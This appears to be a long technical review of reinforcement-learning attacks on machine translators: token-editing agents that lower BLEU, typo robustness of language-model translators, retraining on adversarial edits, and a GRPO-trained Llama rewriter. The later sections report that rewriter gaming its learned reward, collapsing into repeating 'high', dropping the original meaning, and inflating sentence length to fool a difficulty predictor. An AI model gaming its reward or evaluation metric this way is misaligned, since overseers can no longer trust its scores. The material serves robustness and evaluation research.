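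DexChar's average lead over RL-attacker was 13.1 points with separate embeddings, 12.7 with shared ones and 6.5 with mBART's. One would expect a smaller lead when a token has many neighbours, because the program then has more alternatives to UNK. If it draws at random from seven neighbours and UNK, it misspells the token one time in eight, compared with half the time if there is only one neighbour.

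The most common tokens are far more isolated than the rest, with an average of only 1.01 neighbours within the search radius. Because that radius is an average over the whole vocabulary, roughly half of a typical token's ten neighbours should lie within it.

The average of 1.01 could also mean that almost every common token had no neighbour at all. This would follow if the count includes the UNK that RL-attacker assigns to tokens without neighbours, because the count could then never fall below 1. In that case, RL-attacker could already misspell nearly all common tokens, and the 22 points by which DexChar beat it from English to German would need another explanation, such as the new spelling routine or the discriminator's extra data. Zou and colleagues introduced these changes together, so the results can't separate their effects.

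### Would it work on a current translator?

The translators in these tests are a type that many users no longer meet. Peters and Martins put typos into 10 to 100 per cent of the words of a test set and measured how fast COMET fell for four translators. OPUS's English–German model has 74 million parameters and handles a single language pair. NLLB has 3.3 billion and covers 202 languages. Tower is a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general one. The last three columns give the estimated loss in COMET points if every English word contained one typo of that kind, for translation into German:

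| Translator | COMET without typos | Swapped letters | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 84.61 | 73.61 | 56.35 | 74.13 |
| NLLB | 87.82 | 22.45 | 3.73 | 26.20 |
| Tower | 88.21 | 19.42 | 3.21 | 28.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.52 | 3.89 | 1.14 | 8.19 |

DexChar makes all three kinds of change. The translators score within four points of one another on clean text, but a doubled letter lowers OPUS's score 15 times as much as NLLB's. Size alone doesn't explain the difference. With swaps in text being translated into French, the score of M2M, another multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, dropped nearly as much as OPUS's, while that of a similarly sized version of NLLB dropped little.

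The translators that Zou and colleagues trained seem even more fragile. Random typos in about 14 per cent of words lowered the BLEURT score of their English–German system with shared embeddings by 49.5 points. The estimate for OPUS implies that swaps in 14 per cent of words would lower its COMET score by about 10 points. BLEURT and COMET use different scales, but that probably doesn't account for a fivefold gap.

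One possible cause is the vocabulary. Zou and colleagues describe limiting it to the 30,000 most frequent tokens, or 50,000 for mBART, and replacing all others with UNK. A typo can then produce a piece outside the vocabulary, so the translator receives only UNK in its place.

GPT-3.5 also served as the judge. It is an old model, and a yes-or-no question about matching can miss a changed detail. But misspellings hardly affect its own translations, so it could probably understand the edited sentences. It would have had little difficulty with many of the sentences that made the tested translators fail.

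Current language models usually don't need UNK. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes one common solution, byte fallback, in which the vocabulary includes the 256 possible bytes, so the tokeniser can represent any string. Zou and colleagues claim, without testing it, that DexChar still works on such systems, because for them UNK means a rare string and not an unreadable one.

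The claim is right about the mechanics, because the routine only has to check whether a string exists as a single token, which is possible with any vocabulary. *LiteToken* (2026), which proposes removing rarely used tokens from vocabularies, gives the example of "assembly". The word is one token, but adding a third "s" splits it in two, and the second piece, "sembly", is rare. DexChar tries swaps first, so it would write "sasembly" instead, which probably isn't a single token either. But a tokeniser trained on web text may well have a token for a common typo such as "teh", as Altıntaş and colleagues point out, and DexChar's vocabulary check would then reject that typo.

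Such strings may no longer do much harm. In the tests of *LiteToken*, misspellings of this kind lowered the accuracy of the language model Qwen-3 by 1.78 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.98 in the 32-billion-parameter version. An unusual split may not do much harm by itself either. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) left the text unchanged but split it in ways that hadn't occurred in the models' training. Instruction-tuned models kept up to 93.4 per cent of their performance with random splits and 90.8 per cent with single characters. However, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this tolerance varies widely between languages, models and tasks, and that stronger models aren't necessarily more tolerant.

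Large language models are still vulnerable to typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages and found that typos lowered their performance in translation and other tasks. Typos harmed translation from English less than translation into English. An agent trained against such a model could therefore still find translation failures, though its rewards would be smaller and rarer than those DexChar got from small Transformers.

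Users might not run into the failures the agent found. Zhao and colleagues simulated realistic typing errors based on keyboard layouts and which hand types each key. Models performed better on these errors than on arbitrary character changes, possibly because their training data contained similar errors. DexChar's routine uses neighbouring keys only for tokens of up to three characters and otherwise doesn't account for how people type. Its reward favours the changes that do the most damage, which on these models would tend to be misspellings that people seldom make.

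## Which weak points did the edits expose, and does retraining remove them?

Zou and colleagues examined which words RL-attacker had learned to edit, because a developer can't tell from an average fall in BLEU what to repair. The agent had not been given a list of difficult words, so if it edits names far more often than verbs, the translator may well have more trouble with names.

For the Chinese–English subword Transformer, Zou and colleagues used a program to tag each word of the Chinese test sentences with its part of speech, then measured what share of each class the agent edited. They did the same for gradient search and random noise, running every method three times and keeping the overall editing rates similar.

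Random noise fell almost evenly on all classes, whereas the agent more often edited numbers and the names of organisations, people and places. Developers already regard these as hard to translate, and some researchers preprocess names separately for that reason. Less expectedly, the agent also favoured suffixes such as 者, which turns a verb into the person who does it, much like the English "-er".

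In 2025, Zou and colleagues repeated the analysis with DexChar on a Chinese–English translator with a shared vocabulary. DexChar edited similar kinds of words to RL-attacker, but more time nouns and place names, and fewer numbers, conjunctions, set phrases and quantifiers (the measure words that Chinese puts between a number and a noun). Their explanation is that readers can recover a time or a place from a homophone, while the meaning of a number or a conjunction depends on its exact characters. Word length probably contributes too, since a typo in 耶路撒冷 ("Jerusalem") leaves three of its four characters intact, while 五 ("five") has only one character.

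The increases are harder to interpret than the decreases because DexChar edited more words overall, so some classes would have gone up even if the agent's preferences had stayed the same. Dividing its loss on this translator by its loss per edit implies about 10 edits per 100 words, compared with 7 for RL-attacker.

### Are the most edited words the weakest ones?

An edit rate describes the agent's policy, and the translator is only one of the things that shape it.

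Which words an agent edits also depends on the edits available to it. A common number may have other numbers and its own digit form as near neighbours, while a piece of a rare surname may have none, which leaves RL-attacker only a misspelling. The agent may then edit names often because it can misspell them, not because the translator handles them worse than other words. The 2025 analysis gives some support for this. DexChar edited fewer numbers than RL-attacker although both attacked the same translator, so the apparent weak points depend partly on the agent.

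Zou and colleagues also argue that the agent exposes weak points that gradient search misses. But the gradient search they ran samples the positions to edit beforehand, so its edit rates could hardly have shown which classes are difficult for the translator.

A preference for names could also come from a weakness in the discriminator, which steers the agent towards edits that are hard to detect. To notice a changed name, the discriminator must have learned which English name matches which Chinese one, and a rare name offers few chances to learn that.

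BLEU is also biased, because it penalises errors more when they spread over several words. In a 20-word output that otherwise matches its reference exactly, one wrong word in the middle lowers BLEU from 100 to 85.8. If the output instead gets a three-word organisation name wrong, BLEU falls to 74.8. The agent's reward is nearly twice as large for the wrong name, even if the single wrong word was the number of casualties.

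*Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same complaint about BLEU and COMET. A wrong number is often an error in a single token, so it lowers the score only slightly. The agent's preference for numbers is therefore more convincing than its preference for organisation names, because it edited numbers often despite BLEU's small penalty for a wrong one. Perhaps the edits to numbers also disturbed the rest of the sentence.

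A better comparison of the weak points would give the average damage per edit in each class, with the same kind of edit used for every class and people checking the meaning, but neither paper reports one.

### Rewritten numerals and a changed suffix

Individual sentences don't have these problems, because one can read them. Zou and colleagues print two from the Chinese test set.

The first says that 40 million voters will choose the seventh president of France's Fifth Republic from 16 candidates, and the translator handles it well. The agent then writes the ordinals with digits, so 第五 ("fifth") becomes 第5 and 第七 ("seventh") becomes 第7. It also replaces 名, the measure word for the candidates, with 位, and 全国 ("the whole country") with 全国性 ("nationwide"). In the new translation, the voters "will elect five presidents of France and seven presidents of the republic of France".

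The edits keep the meaning, so this is a real translation failure. 第 still marks both numbers as ordinals, and three of the four human references also write "7th" with a digit. 位 is a politer measure word. The adjective 全国性 doesn't fit in front of a number and makes the opening clumsy, but no Chinese reader would think France was electing twelve presidents.

Its cause is less certain. Zou and colleagues attribute it to the numerals and the measure word, but the agent made all of these changes at once, and the edited sentence as printed also lacks its full stop. The digits seem the likely cause because the errors concern the ordinals, but the translator evidently could lose an ordinal without any digits. When gradient search left 第五 as it was and changed the word after it from "republic" to "country", the translator wrote "the five countries" instead of "the fifth country". Undoing the agent's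 edits one at a time would show which mattered.

In the other sentence, the Yemeni authorities are holding the perpetrator, 干案者. The agent replaces the suffix 者 with 方. Zou and colleagues describe both as common suffixes for people with the same meaning, but 方 usually denotes a party to something, as in 买方, the buyer in a sale, so 干案方 is an odd word and might refer to a group. It still means whoever committed the crime. The translator had written "the persons involved in the case", but after the edit it writes "the victim is currently detained by the yemeni authorities". The error may be related to 受害方, a common Chinese word for the injured party that ends in the same suffix.

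BLEU, the agent's own measure, falls with one of these errors and rises with the other. Scored against the four references, with sacreBLEU's smoothing where it applies, the election sentence falls from about 26 to 15. The sentence from Yemen rises from 30.1 to 42.3, even though the new output turns the perpetrator into the victim. Its score rises because the output drops "persons involved in the case", which shared few word sequences with the references, and keeps the parts that matched.

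An edit like this one would have lowered the agent's reward in training, but the trained agent isn't given scores, so it can still make such an edit. A developer who sorted the edited sentences by lost BLEU would wrongly place the sentence from Yemen among those with the smallest losses.

### Edits that improve a translation

Zou and colleagues also reversed the reward, so that an agent earned more when BLEU rose, and excluded edits that produced unknown strings. This agent didn't improve the translations on average, but it did improve what they call "quite a portion" of them, and they print two of these "reinforced examples".

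One sentence reports talks between the Chinese politician Qian Qichen and Tunisia's foreign minister. The translator leaves out the name and writes that Chinese and Tunisian ministers hold talks. After the agent replaces the final full stop with a hyphen, the output names Qian Qichen. The other sentence is about two bus companies whose vehicles park overnight in the Southern District. The translator omits the district until the agent replaces 停泊 with 停车. Both words can mean parking, but 停泊 is more usual for ships, so the agent may simply have chosen a word that the translator handles better in this context.

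These edits reveal failures too, but in the translations of the unedited sentences. Finding these is arguably more useful to a developer than finding a translation that breaks after an edit, because people wrote the unedited sentences.

The edits that raised scores don't amount to a method for improving translations. If small edits push scores up and down more or less at random, some scores will always rise, and Zou and colleagues don't compare their agent with random edits or say what portion of scores rose. Work from the following year suggests that such movement is common. *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) reports volatile translations after extremely minor changes that left the source sentences correct and meaningful. *Sometimes We Want Translationese* (2021) found that even reordering the source improved the translation in rare cases. A broken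 translation may therefore show that the translator is unstable in general, rather than that it has trouble with the particular word the agent edited.

One would also have to know which edits to keep. Peters and Martins tried correcting the spelling of English Reddit posts before Tower translated them into French. A large neural corrector improved the translations of 29.2 per cent of the posts but harmed 34.5 per cent, and the average COMET score fell from 80.65 to 79.34. The average rose to 81.59 when they kept the best-scoring translation of each post, choosing among the translations of the original and of the versions from two correctors. But this selection requires a reference translation, so it can't be used on posts that haven't already been translated.

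### Training on the agent's edits

The usual use for adversarial examples is to add them to the training data. Zou and colleagues let RL-attacker edit all 1.3 million Chinese training sentences, paired each edited sentence with its original English translation, and continued training the subword Transformer on a mixture of edited and unedited pairs. These are the BLEU scores:

| Test set | Before | After |
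|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 44.06 | 43.60 |
| Edited by the agent | 35.48 | 40.31 |
| IWSLT 2011–2017 | 11.27 | 11.73 |

Retraining recovered 4.83 of the 8.58 points lost to the edits, or 56 per cent, but lowered the score on clean text by about half a point. The score also rose by 0.46 points on IWSLT, a collection of talks that neither the original training nor the retraining had used, and Zou and colleagues take this as a sign of better robustness overall. But the gain is small, and the translator handles IWSLT badly both before and after retraining. Without a control that continued training on clean data for just as long, we can't tell whether the edits caused the gain.

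The recovery on edited text is probably smaller than it looks. Some of the agent's edits change a sentence's meaning, and retraining on those sentences with their old translations teaches the translator to ignore the change. For example, if an edit changes "president" to "minister" but the target still has "president", the translator learns that "minister" may be translated as "president". This error then raises the score on the edited test set, because the references there are also unchanged.

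The trained agent always picks the nearest neighbour, so it also replaces a given word with the same substitute throughout the million sentences. The translator can learn these pairs almost like dictionary entries. The same agent produces the test sentences, so they contain the same substitutes.

The 2025 experiment gives a better idea of how far the repair extends, because it also tests each retrained translator on edits that it wasn't trained on. Zou and colleagues retrained their Chinese–English translator with the shared vocabulary on the edits of one agent at a time, for at most one pass through the data. They minimised

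L(X, Y) + 0.2 · L(X′, Y),

where L is the ordinary training loss, X the original source, X′ the edited one and Y the translation. The weight of 0.2 keeps the clean sentences dominant. The scores appear to be BLEU; "mixed" means edits that combine substitutions with character changes, and the random typos affect each token with a probability of 0.1:

| Training | Clean | Random typos | RL-attacker's edits | Mixed edits |
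|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original translator | 23.1 | 16.4 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Retrained on RL-attacker's edits | 22.7 | 16.1 | 22.6 | 17.3 |
| Retrained on DexChar's edits | 21.9 | 18.5 | 21.3 | 22.1 |

Training on RL-attacker's edits removes nearly all the damage those edits do, but it recovers only 0.8 of the 6.6 points lost to mixed edits. On random typos, the translator scores 0.3 points lower after training, a drop that could easily be chance. The table is therefore better evidence that this training fails to help with typos than that it does harm.

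DexChar's edits make better training data. Retraining on them improves the scores in all three noisy columns, including the one for RL-attacker, though there it recovers less than retraining on RL-attacker's own edits does. It also lowers the score on clean text by 1.2 BLEU points. If sentences like the mixed ones made up less than about 18 per cent of what users submit, the retrained translator would be worse overall. That figure is rough because BLEU scores don't average exactly.

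Training on DexChar's edits recovers 85 per cent of the loss from mixed edits but only 31 per cent of the loss from random typos, although the random typos use the same kinds of character change as DexChar. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because random typos more often destroy the meaning, and no training can restore a word that nobody could recognise. The rest suggests that the translator learned the patterns in the agent's edits better than it learned to handle misspelling. The retrained translator also scores 0.2 points higher on the mixed edits than on clean text.

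So retraining fixes the translator's failures on edits it has seen, but only partly on similar ones. The obvious next step for a developer is to train a new agent against the retrained translator. If the new agent soon lowered BLEU as much as the first one did, retraining would have moved the failures to other edits instead of removing them. Neither paper reports this test.

### Do the weak points persist in language models?

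The open models that coped well with typos in Peters and Martins's tests had not been retrained on adversarial edits, and none used other techniques designed for robustness. Their tolerance seems to come from something else, which nobody has fully explained.

That tolerance extends to missing letters, as in the Jerusalem headline, a kind of typo that DexChar never makes. Peters and Martins estimate that if every English word lost one letter before translation into German, COMET scores would fall by 69.4 points for OPUS, 22.1 for NLLB, 18.4 for Tower and only 6.6 for GPT-3.5.

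This also holds for real text. Peters and Martins took social media posts, mostly from Twitter, that annotators had rewritten in standard spelling. They translated both versions and scored the translations with CometKiwi against the cleaned-up post. In the English posts, 6.9 per cent of the words were non-standard. For translation into German, the original spelling lowered the score by 6.54 points for OPUS, but only 2.73 for NLLB, 1.74 for Tower and 1.15 for GPT-3.5. In a separate English–French test, correcting heavily misspelt text before translation raised OPUS's COMET score by more than 40 points, but made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse overall.

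The results are less reassuring outside the European languages. If every word had two adjacent characters swapped, GPT-3.5 would lose 4.4 points when translating German into English but 20.9 when translating Korean, where a swap exchanges two keystrokes that may belong to the same written syllable. The errors that remain can also be hard to spot, because NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent text as typos increased and the translations became less accurate.

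The kind of typo affects how much quality a newer open model loses. Zhao and colleagues put typos into the source sentences for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. When they raised the typo rate from 10 to 70 per cent, its translation score fell from 35.35 to 29.68 with simulated keyboard errors and from 35.20 to 22.47 with errors taken from Wikipedia's edit history, although some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning. Larger models were more robust. Averaged over translation and four other tasks, typos at the 10 per cent rate lowered the smallest Gemma model's score by 9.9 per cent and the largest model's by 3.7 per cent. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores on clean text but did not make the models more robust.

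But these tests provide little evidence about the weak points that the agents found. Zhao and colleagues leave numbers unchanged, whether written in digits or in words, so that a typo can't change a quantity. Their method doesn't support Chinese either, because people type Chinese by sound and then choose the characters. Peters and Martins don't include Chinese, and they report no separate results for names or numbers.

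For numbers there is a direct test. Tang and colleagues collected Chinese and English sentences from real business data, sorted them into ten types of number, and wrote out every acceptable translation of each number by hand. A translation passes if its number matches one of these. They tested nine systems from 2024 or earlier, among them NLLB, Tower and several Llama and Qwen models. These are some of the average pass rates for Chinese to English:

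| Type of number | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Decimals | 0.992 |
| Strings such as telephone numbers | 0.986 |
| Ordinals | 0.961 |
| Fractions | 0.811 |
| Large units | 0.780 |

Ordinals, which failed so badly in the election sentence, are no longer a major problem on unedited text, although about one in 25 is still wrong. Large units are much harder. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so the translator has to convert the number as well as translate it. In one sentence, the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters) translated a company's assets of 350 billion dollars as 3.5 trillion. Bigger models aren't reliably better. From Chinese to English, the 8-billion-parameter Llama translated 87 per cent of large units correctly, and the 70-billion-parameter version 83 per cent.

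The pass rate also misses some errors, because it checks only the number. Google Translate got all four amounts in the company sentence right, and Tang and colleagues count it as the only accurate system there. But its output omits the words "net profit", so the translation gives the company's revenue as both more than 100 billion dollars and 50 million.

To fix the errors with large number units, Tang and colleagues tried putting the conversion rules into the prompt and asking the model to work step by step. The most effective method was to have a language model extract each number with its translation, check the pair with an ordinary conversion program, and replace the wrong translations. This fixes the whole class of errors, including numbers that no agent has tried, and leaves the translator's parameters unchanged. It works because converting 亿 to billions follows a fixed rule, but there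 is no such rule for deciding whether a suffix means a perpetrator or a victim.

*Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations* (2026) says that number translation has received little research and that Tang and colleagues' paper appears to be the only systematic study. All of these results come from models much weaker than today's strongest, which may make fewer such errors.

For other kinds of irregular text, a more direct way to locate weak points would be to use a set of sentences in original and corrected form, with a reference translation for each. One such collection appeared in 2023, although Peters and Martins wrote in 2024 that they knew of none. *RoCS-MT v2 at WMT 2025* (Bawden and Sagot, 2025) describes its second version, which contains English Reddit posts with manually normalised versions, references in five languages, and labels that mark each departure from standard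 English. A developer can compare translations of the original and normalised posts and sort the losses in quality by label, instead of inferring weak points from the edits an agent tends to make.

Even a complete set of typos and numbers would miss some failures of this sort. *Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) gives an example of two Chinese sentences that express disappointment with an event, one formally and the other in social media slang. The model translates the formal sentence into Japanese successfully but loses the slang and tone of the other.

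## What changes when the agent rewrites sentences against a learned score?

RL-attacker and DexChar could hardly turn a formal sentence into slang, because they edit only single tokens. The agent of Zogaj and colleagues is a language model, so it can rewrite the whole sentence. When prompted to make an English sentence harder to translate, it often produces idioms and slang. After training, its rewrites lowered an automatic quality score for two machine translators from 0.63 to 0.48, and human raters also found the translations worse. With further training, the agent's output became almost entirely repetitions of the word "high".

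### Why researchers want harder test sentences

Zou and colleagues wanted to help developers maintain industrial translators, whereas Zogaj and colleagues want better test sets. They start from a complaint the WMT organisers had made in a subtitle the year before: "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". A sentence that every good system translates well can't show which system is better or what still needs work.

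Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that for most passages at least one system received a near-perfect human score, between 90 and 100, even though the organisers had looked for difficult texts. For news, speech and social media, they used a program called Sentinel to predict how well each text would translate, and kept those with the worst predictions. They discarded 90 per cent of the speech recordings this way, then about two thirds of the rest by hand.

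Older test sets are easier still. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model of that name, had people mark the errors that one strong system made on the WMT sets of 2024 and 2026. In widely used languages, the 2024 set was nearly solved and the 2026 set was much harder. The annotators and parts of the procedure differed between the two, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

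However, "easy" applies only to strong systems and well-supported languages. In the 2025 round, even the best system often scored below 90 out of 100 on a passage, and the best translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya, averaged 9.8.

Zogaj and colleagues point out that most natural sentences are easy, so selecting hard ones requires searching through a great many. When asked to invent hard sentences, a language model produces text that is not difficult or varied enough. The researchers therefore rewrite sentences from existing test sets, which supply the variety of topics.

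### Several rewrites of the same sentence

The rewriter is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. To save computation, Zogaj and colleagues train only a small set of added parameters. They prompt the model to write fluent English between half and twice the original length, preserving the meaning as far as possible. They also suggest using idioms, phrasal verbs, wordplay, ambiguity, nested clauses and culturally bound expressions.

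The agent's state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action chooses the next token. The agent receives its reward when the rewrite is complete. It needs only the translations from the translator under test and a program to score them, not the translator's vocabulary or embeddings. In that respect, it is closer to a true black-box method than RL-attacker was.

RL-attacker compared each return with its critic's estimate. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, does without a critic. The model writes a group of G different rewrites of the same sentence, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of rewrite i is

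Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁ … r_G)) / std(r₁ … r_G),

where rᵢ is its reward and std is the standard deviation.

In a hypothetical group of four rewrites with rewards of 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4, the mean is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.447, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training then makes the tokens of the last two rewrites more probable and those of the first two less probable. Every token in a rewrite gets the same advantage, so the agent needs many groups to learn which words cause translation problems.

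Because of the division, only the relative spacing of the rewards matters. Rewards of 1.97, 1.99, 2.01 and 2.03 would give the same four advantages. So when all the rewrites in a group are about equally hard to translate, tiny quirks of the scoring program can affect the update as much as a real translation failure.

The program uses each group for several updates, during which the model drifts away from the version that wrote the rewrites. For token t of rewrite i, let s be its probability under the current model divided by its probability under that earlier version. Training raises the average over all tokens of

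min(s · Aᵢ, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ),

where clip replaces a value outside the stated limits with the nearest limit. If ε were 0.2, a token from a good rewrite would earn nothing more once it had become 1.2 times as probable as before. This keeps one lucky group from changing the model too much.

A further penalty, weighted by β, grows with the distance between the current model and another version of it. In Zogaj and colleagues' printed formula, that version is the one that generated the group, though the formula may simply merge two symbols. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which uses GRPO to train a translator, measures the distance from the model as it was before any training. The choice matters over a long run, because a penalty on each short stretch of training slows the drift without limiting how far the model can go. Zogaj and colleagues give no values for ε and β.

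### Five terms in the reward

With x for the original and y for the rewrite, the main term is

r_td = clip(5 · (QE(x) − QE(y)), −2, 2).

In the best version, QE is the CometKiwi score of a sentence together with its Italian translation, averaged over two translators. The factor of 5 is there because the differences are usually small. Four more terms are meant to keep the rewrite readable:

| Term | Weight | Value before weighting |
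|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 1.0 | r_td, between −2 and 2 |
| Length | 0.4 | highest when the rewrite is about as long as the original; −2 if it is less than half or more than twice as long |
| Similarity | 0.8 | 0.5 if the two sentence embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.70, otherwise −0.5 |
| Acceptability | 0.5 | from −1 to 1, according to a classifier of well-formed English |
| Errors | 0.2 | 1 − 2 · log(1 + e) for e errors found by a grammar checker, but at least −2 |

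The weights determine how far the CometKiwi score must drop to offset a violation of each constraint. Falling below the similarity threshold lowers the reward by 0.8 · 1 = 0.8 points. The difficulty term makes up for this if the CometKiwi score drops by a further 0.16, about as much as the trained agent lowered it on average. Going from fully acceptable to fully unacceptable English lowers the reward by 1 point, which a drop of 0.20 offsets. The first grammar error lowers it by 0.28 (with natural logarithms), which a drop of 0.06 offsets. An agent that found a sufficiently damaging phrase would therefore get a higher reward by ignoring the meaning altogether.

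The group comparison also cancels any part of the reward that is the same for every rewrite. QE(x) depends only on the original sentence, so it shifts all the rewards in a group equally and doesn't affect the advantages, unless the limit of 2 applies. In effect, the agent learns to make QE(y) as low as possible, whatever the original scored. The similarity term also cancels when every rewrite in the group passes the threshold.

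### What happened to Meghan

One WMT25 sentence, about a celebrity who tries to "flog poshness to the little people", begins "Meghan's rebranded herself". The trained agent's rewrite begins "Meghan's gone all high-end hip" and ends with her "slumming it with the common folk".

CometKiwi scored NLLB's translation of the original sentence 0.69 and the Helsinki model's 0.49, an average of 0.59. Their translations of the rewrite scored 0.53 and 0.46, an average of 0.495. The difficulty term is therefore 5 · (0.59 − 0.495) = 0.475. Most of it comes from NLLB, because the Helsinki model's translation of the original had already scored badly.

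Without the reinforcement learning, the same Llama model made the sentence easier to translate, although it was prompted to make it harder. It replaced the compressed British slang with plain explanations, writing that Meghan was repositioning herself as "a high-end lifestyle influencer" and peddling "luxury to the masses", and added that the masses were growing sceptical. Both translations scored 0.85, so the difficulty term would be −1.3. The rewrite has 37 words to the original's 15, which would subtract another 0.8.

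The trained agent's version nearly reverses the meaning but keeps the sarcasm, the name and the contrast between rich and ordinary people. That may be enough for an embedding similarity of 0.70, since embeddings depend heavily on topic, but the paper doesn't report the value.

Because CometKiwi never compares the rewrite with the original, only the similarity term discourages such changes. An earlier version of that term kept growing as the rewrite approached the original. The agent then made only minimal edits, and its output collapsed sooner, so Zogaj and colleagues used the threshold instead.

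Losing the original meaning is tolerable in a test set, because a test sentence only has to be good English and hard to translate. But anyone who uses the rewritten set has to commission new reference translations, hire raters or use a score that doesn't need references.

### How much harder did the sentences become?

Zogaj and colleagues trained four agents. Two earned their difficulty reward from CometKiwi with a single translator, and another from CometKiwi with both. The last one earned it from Sentinel, which looks only at the source. These are the results on the English texts of WMT25, with lower scores meaning harder sentences:

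| | Sentinel | CometKiwi, NLLB | CometKiwi, Helsinki | Average CometKiwi | Grammar errors per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.45 |
| Untrained Llama | −1.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.06 |
| Trained on NLLB | −1.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| Trained on Helsinki | −1.91 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| Trained on both | −1.95 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 1.36 |
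| Trained on Sentinel | −2.01 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.88 |

The untrained model left the scores almost unchanged when given the same prompt, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the fall. Grammar errors don't explain it either, because every agent's rewrites contain them less often than the originals do. The agent trained on both translators kept the texts at about their original length and used slightly shorter words.

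An agent trained on one translator lowered the other's scores nearly as much. RL-attacker's edits had similarly transferred between architectures. Here the two translators share both an input and a scorer, CometKiwi, so the transfer could come from sentences that are hard for any translator or from sentences that CometKiwi tends to penalize.

The agent trained on both translators beat each single-translator agent on that agent's own translator. Zogaj and colleagues suggest that averaging across the two translators makes the reward more stable. This is plausible, since a rewrite that degrades only one translator's output earns half as much, but they report only one run of each agent.

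All four agents trained on the same WMT25 texts. On WMT24, which was new to it, the agent trained on both translators lowered the average score from 0.74 to 0.54, while the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.76. On the five sets from 2019 to 2023, the same agent lowered the averages from 0.82–0.85 to 0.61–0.63. By this score, its rewrites made the older sets about as hard as the unedited WMT25 set.

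Comparisons between years are rough, however, because the WMT25 texts average 120 words, while those from 2019 to 2023 average between 24 and 30. Learned metrics have been validated mostly on single sentences, as Kocmi and colleagues warn, and may score longer texts differently. Absolute scores are also a poor guide to translation quality. When Kocmi's team used a larger version of CometKiwi to score WMT25's professional human translations, the average was 0.55.

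The larger problem is that CometKiwi was both the agent's reward and the measure of its success. The paper calls the score "COMET" throughout, but its list of models shows that the same CometKiwi checkpoint was used for both. Testing on new sentences doesn't solve this, because if the agent had learned phrases that get a low CometKiwi score however they are translated, the score would fall on WMT24 too.

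### What the human raters found

The independent check is a rating by ten native speakers of German with advanced English. Each rated 30 of the same 50 WMT25 passages. They saw the original, the untrained model's rewrite and the trained agent's rewrite in random order, each with NLLB's German translation. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 100, were:

| | Grammar of the English | Naturalness of the English | Quality of the translation |
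|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.75 | 67.10 | 56.51 |
| Untrained Llama | 74.79 | 64.43 | 57.56 |
| Trained agent | 67.13 | 60.01 | 41.29 |

Translation quality fell by 15.2 points (27 per cent of its original rating), naturalness by 7.1 and grammar by 2.6. The CometKiwi score fell by 24 per cent on the Italian translations. The scales aren't equivalent, but these figures don't suggest that the agent lowered the score mainly by exploiting the scorer's errors at this stage.

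The rewards came only from Italian translations, so the German results also show that the rewrites work for a language not used in training. They don't show that the rewrites work on new texts, or with a new translator, because NLLB had supplied half of the reward. German and Italian are also well-supported European languages.

Zogaj and colleagues argue that stranger English does not by itself explain the worse translations. Less grammatical passages tended to get worse translations among the originals (a correlation of 0.48) and among the untrained model's rewrites (0.59). For the trained agent's rewrites, translation quality had a correlation of only 0.17 with grammaticality and 0.20 with naturalness, and with 50 passages neither differs reliably from zero.

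This shows that the worst translations didn't come from the oddest rewrites. Oddness could still have contributed, because if the agent makes nearly every sentence about equally odd, the correlation among its rewrites will be low either way. The sizes of the drops are better evidence against oddness as the explanation, since the untrained model's rewrites also lost 2.7 points of naturalness without harming the translation.

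The automatic judge, another copy of Llama, scored the rewrites as more natural than the originals (87 versus 82 out of 100), but people preferred the originals. The agent started from the same model, so the judge may be biased toward text like the agent's.

### Why training on Sentinel failed

Sentinel needs no translation, so training with it would take much less compute. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a network that learned to predict human ratings of translations from the source text alone. Its inventors built it to pick up spurious correlations between low ratings and features of the source, such as length, but those correlations are useful for finding hard texts.

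To test such predictors, Proietti and colleagues ranked source texts by predicted difficulty and compared the order with human ratings of each system's translations, where a score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. An improved Sentinel reached 0.182, the best result for a method that doesn't use the translations under evaluation. Ranking by number of tokens reached 0.121, and prompting GPT-4o reached at most 0.080. Scores are low partly because the same text can be hard for one system or language and easy for another. A predictor that isn't given the system or the language could reach at most 0.224.

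Sentinel is therefore about as good as a predictor of its kind can be, but the agent trained on it made the translations slightly better. The agent learned to join short sentences into very long ones. In one example, it turned a series of questions about the letters on telephone keys into a single sentence of nearly 50 words, joined by commas. A readability index that counts long words per sentence rose from 3.5 for the originals to 21.6 for the rewrites.

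In natural text, long, dense sentences often have difficult content, so length helps predict a poor translation. But lengthening an easy text doesn't make its content difficult. A feature that helps find poor translations among existing texts can therefore stop being useful when an agent adds that feature itself.

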